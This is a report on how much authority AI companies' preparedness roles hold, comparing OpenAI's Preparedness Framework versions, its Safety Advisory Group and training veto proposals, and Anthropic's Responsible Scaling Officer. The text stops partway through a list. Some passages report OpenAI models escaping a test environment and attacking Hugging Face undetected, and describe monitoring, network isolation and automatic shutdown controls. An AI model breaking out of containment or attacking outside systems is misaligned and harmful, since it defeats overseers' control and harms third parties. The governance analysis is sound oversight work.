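# Preparedness roles at AI companies: how much authority they hold and whether they will become standard

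## What a preparedness role is and what counts as authority

A preparedness role is a post or team at an AI company that judges whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe and what the company must have in place before releasing it. The best-known examples are the Head of Preparedness at OpenAI and the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic. It is not clear from the titles whether the people who hold them can stop anything, and the companies' own documents answer this only in part.

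This report covers frontier AI companies, often called labs, which train models at or near the limit of current capability. Several have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds one in a model. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. Preparedness roles exist largely to carry out these frameworks.

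### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest example of the usual sequence. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself).

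Staff first test what the model can do, using a version that almost never refuses, to find out how much a determined attacker could extract from it. They treat the result as a lower bound because better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities keep appearing. They start with automated tests, and if these leave doubt, the company can order slower "deep dives", such as attacks on the model by human experts or studies in a biology laboratory.

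The results are then compared with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could. It reaches Critical if it can, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release: refusals, monitoring, access limits and security controls. A Critical model also needs them during development.

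Safeguards never remove all the danger, so someone has to decide whether to accept the risk that remains, called the residual risk. That judgment is the core of deciding whether to release a model.

OpenAI's Astra model is a recent example of the first half of the sequence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named it as the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The designation brought stronger safeguards.

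People make several judgements in this sequence. They decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether the safeguards suffice, and whether to accept the remaining risk. Test scores inform the threshold decision, but OpenAI describes it as a holistic judgement on all the evidence. Different people can make these judgements, so someone with a great deal of say over what the tests mean may have no say over what the company does next.

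A right to block a release also gives its holder no say over earlier steps unless the rules grant it, and someone might want to stop those steps too. Companies use their models internally long before customers see them, and training itself can be dangerous once a model can attack computer systems. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, likewise treats research, internal deployment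 and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards.

### The job OpenAI advertised

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team on 26 October 2023, in an update written for the UK's AI Safety Summit. OpenAI put Aleksander Madry in charge and asked the team to assess frontier models for catastrophic risks and write the policy for responding to them. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of that policy, a beta, on 18 December. Madry moved to other work in 2024, and by the end of 2025 the team had no permanent head.

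In late December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the vacancy on social media and warned that it would be "a stressful job" (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). OpenAI's advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, offered $555,000 a year plus equity. The new head would lead "a small, high-impact team" within Safety Systems, the department that builds evaluations and safeguards for OpenAI's models.

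The new head would own the preparedness strategy "end-to-end". They would build the capability evaluations, establish the threat models (accounts of how a given ability could lead to a given disaster), oversee the design of safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and revise the framework as new risks appeared. OpenAI wanted deep technical expertise and someone able to "align diverse stakeholders around safety decisions". Quartz described the role as closer to "industrial plumbing" than moral philosophy, which is about right, since most of the advertisement concerns building and running a testing system that can keep up with frequent product launches.

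The advertisement says the head would guide the interpretation of evaluation results and ensure that they "directly inform launch decisions". Informing a decision is less than making it, and the advertisement does not mention a power to delay or refuse a launch. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) went further than the advertisement, saying the duties included determining when a model needs additional safeguards or restrictions on deployment. A strong head might well do that in practice, but OpenAI did not write it down. Under the company's framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on the company's compliance with Californian and European law, lists the post among those who may propose updates to that document.

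A job advertisement does not formally define a role's authority. A head of preparedness whom the chief executive trusts could get a launch postponed with one conversation, even if no published rule gave them that power. Such informal influence may matter more from day to day than anything on paper, but it can disappear when the holder, the chief executive or the commercial pressure changes, and outsiders cannot check that it exists.

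### Five levels of authority

"Authority" can mean several different relationships to a decision, listed below from weakest to strongest, each with an example from current practice.

1. Supplying information. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four outside organisations, evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.
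2. Recommending. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, assesses the residual risk and, in the words of OpenAI, advises leadership on "whether it’s safe enough to deploy".
3. Giving a sign-off that the rules require. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk assessment (roughly, how much its model adds to the danger that already exists), its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with rights in the company's governance, must approve the risk report, as Williams and Freund explain.
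4. Stopping a step, subject to being overruled. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, the safety, security and research teams on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Presumably their superiors can restart it.
5. Stopping a step finally. OpenAI's board may reverse a decision of the company's leadership and order a different course, and the framework provides no appeal.

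Supplying information and recommending are both forms of advisory authority, meaning a right to be heard without a right to decide. Test results can be read in more than one way, but a chief executive who wants to release a model despite a recommendation against it has to overrule somebody, and OpenAI keeps a record of its advisory group's reasoning. This has some deterrent effect, but the group cannot delay a decision, because OpenAI allows its leadership to decide without the group's participation and says the group has no ability to "filibuster".

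When a launch requires someone's sign-off, it has to wait if that person is slow, unconvinced or on holiday, whereas it can go ahead without an adviser's agreement. The people who want to proceed therefore have to persuade the signatory. It also matters what needs the signature. In the Anthropic example, the board and the trust approve a risk report in one special case. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could go further and require board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability.

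The value of a provisional stop depends on how fast the harm would come. If a model is breaking out of its test environment, half an hour may be decisive, and it hardly matters that a manager can lift the pause the next morning. But when a stop blocks a release and the chief executive can lift it at once, it achieves little more than a recommendation would, except that the chief executive must act for the release to proceed.

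A strict veto lets its holder stop a step alone, even when others with authority want to go ahead. A required sign-off is close to a veto when a single person holds it and is free to refuse. It is not a veto if someone else can waive the requirement or replace that person.

### What makes a formal right usable

Formal authority may be of little use to someone who lacks the means to exercise it, such as information. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not monitor all of its internal runs in which models used tools. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment in that period and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and no one noticed the breakout for months. Even a strong veto would not have helped during those months, because its holder would not have known about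 the breakout.

Preparedness staff have less time than the frameworks suggest. In its job advertisement, OpenAI asked for evaluations that work "across rapid product cycles" and for a leader used to tight timelines. Automated tests suit that pace, but laboratory studies with human participants do not, even though they are the kind of evidence that might justify holding a model back. Whoever sets the launch date therefore partly limits what preparedness staff can find out before launch.

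A preparedness role's authority also depends on staff and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, which is more than a small team could supply from its own allocation. Another OpenAI job advertisement, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, describes the team as setting targets for safeguards and then "partnering with other staff" to reach them, so the team depends on colleagues who have other priorities and other managers. OpenAI's leadership decides what resources the framework gets. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals, which they think would cost relatively little and make the company more accountable.

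Authority also depends on protection from removal. The Head of Preparedness post was "at-will", meaning that OpenAI could end the employment at any time without showing cause. This is normal in the United States, and nothing suggests that OpenAI singled the post out, but it is a weakness in a job that may require telling the chief executive not to launch. The pay is another weakness, because OpenAI reserved the right to adjust it based on company results, and the equity gives the holder a personal stake in the company's commercial success.

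The last condition is access to the board. If the chief executive makes the release decision, a safety officer who disagrees needs access to someone above the chief executive. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can review decisions and demand reports, but under the framework it demands them from leadership, whose decisions it reviews. Any employee may raise concerns through a general company policy, but neither the framework nor the advertisement gives the Head of Preparedness direct access to the committee.

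### Title, function and decision right

A preparedness role can involve a title, a function and a decision right, and these may not become standard together. The title is a name such as Head of Preparedness. The function is testing for dangerous capabilities and checking the safeguards. The decision right is the power to stop a training run, an internal deployment or a release.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 separated them. The company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run preparedness. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July the company merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president as its head of safety left. The department in the December advertisement therefore no longer had the same place in the company. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team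 at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. It told TNW that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for self-improvement, who all report to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both accounts say the work was divided by subject, but they differ over whether what is left should count as a team. Scandinaro moved to a narrower role, studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

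The function therefore continued, although the person with the title went elsewhere. It is debatable whether the function is now weaker. TNW pointed out that no single team now sees the whole picture, but also that a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed", whereas specialists who sit beside the engineers may catch problems sooner. Both points seem right, and both concern the quality of the assessments.

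On paper, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the chief executive or a delegate decided what to do about it. TNW wrote that under the old structure a named team had "owned that call" when a model reached a critical threshold, but the framework had not given the Preparedness team that decision right, so the reorganisation could not have taken it away. Someone at OpenAI did use such a power in August, when the company slowed its training, but OpenAI has not said who.

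In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The Responsible Scaling Officer still oversees compliance with the policy, but the policy now commits the company to less, a change that a count of titles would miss.

Each of the three also needs different evidence. Job advertisements and staff pages show that a title has spread. Published test results and safeguards reports show that a company performs the function, though not how well. Evidence of the decision right has to be either a written rule on who may stop what and who may overrule them, or a known case where someone in the role said no and the company stopped.

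## How a release decision is made at OpenAI

OpenAI decides on releases under its Preparedness Framework. The latest published version is the second, from April 2025. The framework applies to any release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with. This includes every frontier model meant for outside users, powerful AI agents that only OpenAI staff will use, minor updates that turn out unexpectedly capable, and large changes to an existing model's availability, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework applies.

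### From test scores to a recommendation

Staff first run automated tests on the model. For each test, OpenAI has already set an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff then send the SAG a Capabilities Report with the scores and anything that might affect how to interpret them.

The SAG can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards. It can also find that the model has not crossed one and recommend no further action, but under OpenAI's wording, it can do so on scores alone only if they stayed below the indicative thresholds. If the scores are inconclusive, it can ask for a deep dive.

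When a model crosses a threshold, staff prepare a second document, the Safeguards Report. They list the ways the release could lead to severe harm, match each one to safeguards, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, estimate the remaining risk and note the gaps in their information. OpenAI wants separate arguments about malicious users and about misaligned models, meaning models that act harmfully without anyone asking them to. For malicious users, the company might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, and support this by measuring how much effort skilled testers need to get around the refusals. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse earlier safeguards, so the report will often contain little that is new.

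The SAG weighs the two reports together with the threat model and the danger that other companies' models already pose. It can then reach one of three findings:

1. It is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, and recommends release.
2. It needs more evidence about how well the safeguards work, and asks for it.
3. The safeguards are insufficient, and it recommends stronger ones or different conditions for the release.

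The list does not include a plain "do not release". The third finding comes closest, but it describes what would make a release acceptable, and OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". An adviser who can suggest a compromise is more useful than one who can only object. For example, giving a model to a small group of vetted security researchers may be safe when giving it to everyone is not. But the SAG has no standard way to report that no safeguard it knows of would be enough, which is when its advice would matter most.

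The recommendation and the reasons for it then go to the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, who decides whether to release the model. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope and results of the tests and its reasons for going ahead. It does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation, though employees can ask for a summary, subject to limits on sensitive information. Employees could therefore find out if the chief executive overruled the group, but people outside the company would have to rely on those employees or on OpenAI's own account.

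### Who has the last word

Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out who holds authority in about a page. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a majority of members cannot bind the chair. Leadership makes all final decisions, accepts the residual risk and provides the resources for safeguards. It can also decide without the SAG, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. The board may reverse leadership's decisions or order a different course.

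The SAG also recommends changes to the framework, and leadership decides whether to make them. A chief executive can therefore change an inconvenient rule unless the board steps in.

OpenAI's rules do not clearly settle what happens if the SAG finds the safeguards on a model with High capability insufficient and the chief executive wants to release it anyway. OpenAI prohibits releasing such a model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it makes the SAG responsible for judging whether they do. Read strictly, this forbids the release. But OpenAI also writes that leadership can "approve or reject" the SAG's recommendations. This second passage probably prevails, since the right to reject recommendations would mean nothing if they were binding. The chief executive could then release the model without breaking procedure, but would have to maintain that the safeguards were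 sufficient against the written judgement of the company's own advisers.

### If a rival releases first

OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

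The reasoning is about marginal risk. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusals and access checks prevent less harm than before but burden legitimate users just as much. Keeping the old standard might then do little except send customers to the less careful company.

The weakness is that OpenAI's minimum safeguards would depend on those of the least careful company. OpenAI would need to be only somewhat more protective than that company, and it would judge for itself whether its release added meaningful risk. If several developers reasoned this way, each might correctly find that its own release added little risk while the total kept growing. OpenAI says it wants to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", and its duty to announce any adjustment helps, because critics could at least challenge the change.

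The chief executive would decide whether to use the clause after hearing from the SAG, because OpenAI gives nobody outside its usual process a say. Anthropic, however, needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when it relies on a marginal risk argument to justify going ahead. The SAG also applies a milder form of this reasoning in OpenAI's ordinary reviews, where it considers rivals' models whenever it judges whether safeguards suffice. OpenAI does not require public acknowledgement of that step.

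### What the Preparedness team lost between versions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had the same final decision-maker and much the same wording on the SAG and the board, but it also gave specific duties to a named team. The Preparedness team ran the evaluations, kept a scorecard of each model's risk before and after safeguards, looked for dangers that nobody had yet listed, and forecast when models would become more dangerous. Every month it sent a report, with any protective measures it proposed, to the SAG, leadership and the board. If a severe risk developed quickly, it could ask the SAG for a fast-track review. The team could not stop anything, but its monthly reports could bring bad news to the board without relying on the chief executive to pass it on.

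Version 2 does not mention a Preparedness team. Some of the team's work continues under an unspecified "we", which still runs evaluations and can still request a fast track. The monthly report is gone, and the SAG now receives a report for each covered release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information, but OpenAI has dropped its 2023 promises to give the board appropriate documentation without being asked and to consult the board when appointing the SAG.

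Version 2 gave OpenAI more discretion over outside checks. Under the 2023 text, independent third parties would audit the scorecard evaluations at a frequency set by the SAG, or when leadership or the board asked. Under version 2, outsiders test a model's capabilities or safeguards if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

OpenAI cut back safety drills the most. In 2023 it planned to hold at least one a year to rehearse its response to a fast-moving emergency, including whether that response would hold up under commercial pressure. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* singled out the drills and the dedicated team as welcome improvements to safety culture. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI "deprioritized" the drills in favour of continually attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. These attacks are a valuable test of the safeguards,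 but they don't show whether managers would actually stop a launch when told to, which a drill could show.

The release rule changed as well. In 2023 OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower. Staff were to measure this by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards on. OpenAI later called that method flawed, presumably because a determined attacker may still get a model to do what it refused to do in a test. Version 2 requires each safeguard to be judged on its own evidence, which is a better method. But it also makes it harder to show that a chief executive has broken the rule, because version 2's wording, "sufficiently minimize", leaves more room for argument than a score.

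OpenAI also dropped a fixed trigger for testing. The 2023 rules called for new evaluations whenever effective compute (training effort, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Version 2 ties testing mainly to planned releases, with checkpoints during development when OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk.

### Working through a "critical" forecast

The 2023 document ends with two imaginary cases. In the second, the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting models. It revises its forecasts and expects a model to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity within six months, when the model finishes training. The team puts this in its report and asks for a fast track.

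The SAG and the chief executive accept the evidence. OpenAI must therefore not continue training the model until it has safeguards that will keep the risk at "high" or below, and it must tighten security against the people who would now want to steal the model. The SAG draws up a plan with the relevant teams, the chief executive approves it, and the board does not overrule him. The Preparedness team keeps testing every month and concludes that the safeguards are enough. An outside auditor confirms this before development reaches the critical level, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

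Everyone in the story agrees at every step, so it gives no example of a dispute. The rules make it possible to work out what each party could have done in one:

- The Preparedness team could start the process but could not halt the training. Without its warning the others might never have looked at the problem, but after the warning the training could continue until the chief executive agreed to stop it.
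- The SAG could dispute the forecast. It could not bury it, because its chair had to forward each case to leadership and share it with the board.
- The chief executive could halt the training or let it continue.
- The board could reverse either choice, but only by acting. If it did nothing, the chief executive's decision stood.
- The auditor could refuse to confirm the result. This looks like a required sign-off, but OpenAI allowed for the possibility that no suitable auditor existed, and it left final decisions about audits to leadership, subject to the board.

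It is less clear how the same forecast would enter the process under version 2, which has no monthly report and names no team entitled to a fast track. The SAG may order a deep dive when automated tests suggest that a model is nearing a Critical threshold. If a model reaches one, OpenAI's policy is still to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

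### The Head of Preparedness in the documents

Neither version of the framework gives any power to a Head of Preparedness. The 2023 document assigns duties to the team and does not mention its head. The only safety executive with a role in version 2 is the "safety organization leader", who works with the SAG to oversee how the company designs and follows the framework. The framework does not list the SAG's members, so the Head of Preparedness might still have sat on it. The head would in any case have influenced the reports the SAG received, but the framework guarantees neither the seat nor the influence.

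The post does appear in OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, but its holder shares the right to propose updates with the SAG, the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department then decides which updates are necessary. Within three months, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had left the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and Dylan Scandinaro, who held the preparedness post, had moved to other work.

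The compliance document makes OpenAI OpCo LLC legally responsible for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European Union's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks covered by the European rules. OpenAI also promises to withhold any model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to record why it considers a released model's risk acceptable. The harms covered by the document start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework, so regulators may have more to examine than before. But OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for details of who makes deployment decisions.

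Early critics wanted more people to have the power to block a release. *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, recommended giving both the chair of the SAG and the head of Preparedness a veto over models. Another, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, proposed requiring four groups to sign off on a risky release and giving each a "big red button" for emergencies. It cited the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it, while the people who decided were under political pressure.

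The comparison is fair as far as the rules go, since the SAG is in the same position as those engineers. Such vetoes can let one badly informed or overcautious person block a sound release, and when many people must agree, it can become unclear who is responsible for the result. Neither objection rules out a compromise in which one named person is responsible for approving a release and someone else can block it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue for roughly this arrangement in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). They point out that before a rocket launch each station reports in turn, and a single "no-go" delays the launch.

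### A veto over training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for training frontier models with reinforcement learning. The guidelines require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a training run. Aviation and nuclear power use similar documents.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The training team makes a safety case that explains how it trains the model to behave well, isolates it from other systems, and monitors it. Another employee looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to several senior leaders, including the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.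 Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and the leaders in charge of the run answer for it in their performance reviews.

Two of the three named reviewers come from research and have an interest in the run succeeding. This matters less than it would if the decision were made by majority vote, because they cannot outvote a head of safety who refuses.

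The headline on 卜's article presents the veto as a power that executives already have. OpenAI was more cautious, calling the document "initial guidelines", writing that safety documentation "should be required", and saying it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, likewise says each leader "should" be able to veto a run, and adds that OpenAI had begun to put the recommendations into practice and expected to change them. The veto is therefore best described as a recommendation that OpenAI says it is implementing. No published rule makes it binding, so an employee could not point to a broken clause if a run went ahead over the head of safety's objection.

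The automatic safeguards seem to have advanced further. Under the August 30-minute rule, staff had to pause the activity themselves, but the September guidelines call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), by November OpenAI was training models without an internet connection and automatically stopping work if its monitoring detected that a model had got online. It could also cut off a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction.

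Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, the ability to stop a system, from institutional control, which depends on identifiable people having the information, authority, independence and time to use that ability. The 35 seconds measure technical control and don't show who may order a stop when a senior colleague wants the work to continue.

The reviewers' evidence may also be poor. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a related plan, under which a company would have to halt development if outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so approval would rest on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to continue, and would make risky work look respectable. The pressure would probably be worse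 for reviewers who work for the company. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard.

But weak evidence has a different effect under a veto. The chief executive can release a model even if the SAG remains unconvinced, whereas in the proposed training process one unconvinced reviewer can stop the run. The veto helps only if reviewers are willing to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and the accounts of the September guidelines contain no example of a veto.

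### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment. The press, including Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reported this as a rewrite. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) dates most of the framework to December 2023 and reports that OpenAI thought it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. That date is too early for the capability thresholds, which OpenAI revised heavily in 2025, but about right for the clauses on who decides.

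A third version of the Preparedness Framework does not seem to have appeared by early December. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page in the second week of November did not include a new framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, covers what the third version was supposed to cover, from training to deployment, but there is no sign that it replaces the framework.

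The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. In August, a month before *Path to Astra*, it reported preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By then it had paused some of Astra's training and then tightened its safeguards for the model. OpenAI may regard those safeguards as the Critical standard that version 2 requires. If so, it has not yet written them into the framework.

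### Where each party stands

The table applies the five levels of authority, from supplying information (1) to stopping a step finally (5), to OpenAI's published documents.

| Party | Formal power | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Test models or safeguards when OpenAI asks | 1 |
| Preparedness team, 2023 version | Report monthly, propose measures, request a fast track | 2 |
| Head of Preparedness | Propose changes to the compliance document | 2, for that document only |
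| Safety Advisory Group | Decide whether the framework applies, judge risk and safeguards, advise on release | 2 for releases |
| Safety, security and research teams on call | Pause an activity after an unresolved alert | 4, for training and testing |
| Senior reviewers in the September guidelines | Veto a training run | 4 or 5, if OpenAI adopts the rule |
| Chief executive or delegate | Make all final decisions on release | 4 |
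| Board | Reverse any of those decisions | 5 |

The reviewers' level is uncertain because the published accounts do not make clear whether the chief executive could overrule them. The chief executive is at level 4 because the board can reverse a refusal to release as well as an approval. Nobody is at level 3, because no release at OpenAI needs a second person's approval. The people who know the most about a model's dangers can warn and recommend, but one person's approval is enough unless the board intervenes. The chief executive can delegate that decision, and the framework does not require OpenAI to disclose who the delegate is.

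## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic requires two people to approve a release, whereas at OpenAI one person can do so. Anthropic's two approvers are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary safety framework. Anthropic handles its legal duties under California's AI law in a separate compliance document, according to its *Voluntary commitments*. Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times since September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

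### Why the policy came with an officer

Anthropic (2023) presented the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment meant to establish "clear expectations and accountability". Each capability threshold required a matching set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, first activated in May 2025, mainly guards against people with modest resources using a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

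Someone has to apply such rules and tell colleagues to wait if the safeguards are not ready. The first RSP also committed Anthropic to appointing an RSO, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic (2026) later described the policy as an "internal forcing function", meant to make important safeguards a requirement for training and launching models. Naming an officer presumably helped, since staff would know whose approval they needed.

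### What the officer decides

In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the RSO is "a designated member of staff" responsible for implementing the policy. Anthropic lists six duties and notes that there may be others:

1. Propose updates to the policy as needed.
2. Approve "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.
3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
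4. Oversee the policy's implementation, including "the allocation of sufficient resources".
5. Receive and address reports of possible non-compliance.
6. Make judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

The second duty matters most, and Anthropic carries it out mainly through its Risk Reports, published every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those already covered. Company specialists draft the report, then colleagues and usually some outside experts look for weaknesses in the reasoning. The draft and the internal comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that depend on it.

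The RSO decides jointly with the chief executive. The natural reading is that both must approve a plan, so either can stop it. But Anthropic has not written down what happens if they disagree, and the policy has no clause on who appoints or dismisses the RSO. If the chief executive can replace an RSO who refuses, the refusal only delays the plan and causes the chief executive some embarrassment.

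It is also unclear how the joint decision applies to a particular launch, because Risk Reports are published on a schedule and most launches fall between them. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The approval procedure covers Risk Reports but does not mention these analyses. For such a launch, the RSO has only the general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, although the power to interpret the policy presumably includes deciding which decisions are relevant.

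Acting alone, the RSO can interpret the policy and can find that the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much for an outsider to judge its conclusions. If the report covers a "highly capable" model, that finding obliges Anthropic to commission an external review. The chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can each make the same finding.

The board usually learns of a decision after the chief executive and the RSO have made it. They must "promptly" send the board and the LTBT their decision, the Risk Report and the internal feedback on it. The board and the LTBT have to approve the report only when an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic must analyse its competitors' models whenever it relies even partly on such an argument, so an argument can require this analysis without requiring the board's approval.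 The RSO's power of interpretation matters here too, because someone has to decide whether the argument's role is major.

The officer's position is weaker on resources. The RSO oversees whether the policy gets enough money and staff, but Anthropic does not give the post a budget, a headcount or a share of computing power.

### Reports of non-compliance

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. The RSO is one recipient, and staff must also be able to go to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, take corrective action if the report is substantiated, document its findings and protect whoever made the report from retaliation.

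Every quarter the company updates the board on these reports, including those it could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. The text makes Anthropic responsible for these updates, without specifying that the RSO delivers them. In early 2026 Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help when they are unsure and don't want to make an accusation.

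Under these provisions, an RSO who had approved a questionable deployment could not keep a complaint about it from the board, at least if the company followed its own rules.

### What changed between versions 2 and 3

Anthropic expanded the RSO's duties in version 2.0, in October 2024. It also introduced Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, required internal critics to examine them, and dropped the idea of having the board approve its tests in advance. Anthropic kept the post in version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, and described the new governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. None of the four revisions since then lists a change to the officer's duties.

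The rules that the officer enforces changed much more. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, an assessment had two acceptable outcomes. Either the model was far enough from the capability thresholds for the existing safeguards to suffice, or it had crossed one and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. If Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The officer could compare the actual safeguards with the required ones and, if the actual ones fell short, cite the company's public pledge not to train or deploy in that case.

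Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy replaced most of this with judgements about arguments. Anthropic now considers detailed lists of future safeguards "overly rigid". In each Risk Report, it must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. Its safety roadmap sets public goals, not "hard commitments".

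The RSO can still insist on several firm promises. Anthropic must keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse, publish its Risk Reports on time, and either keep its practices in line with those reports or disclose the differences. It must also delay development and deployment in two situations:

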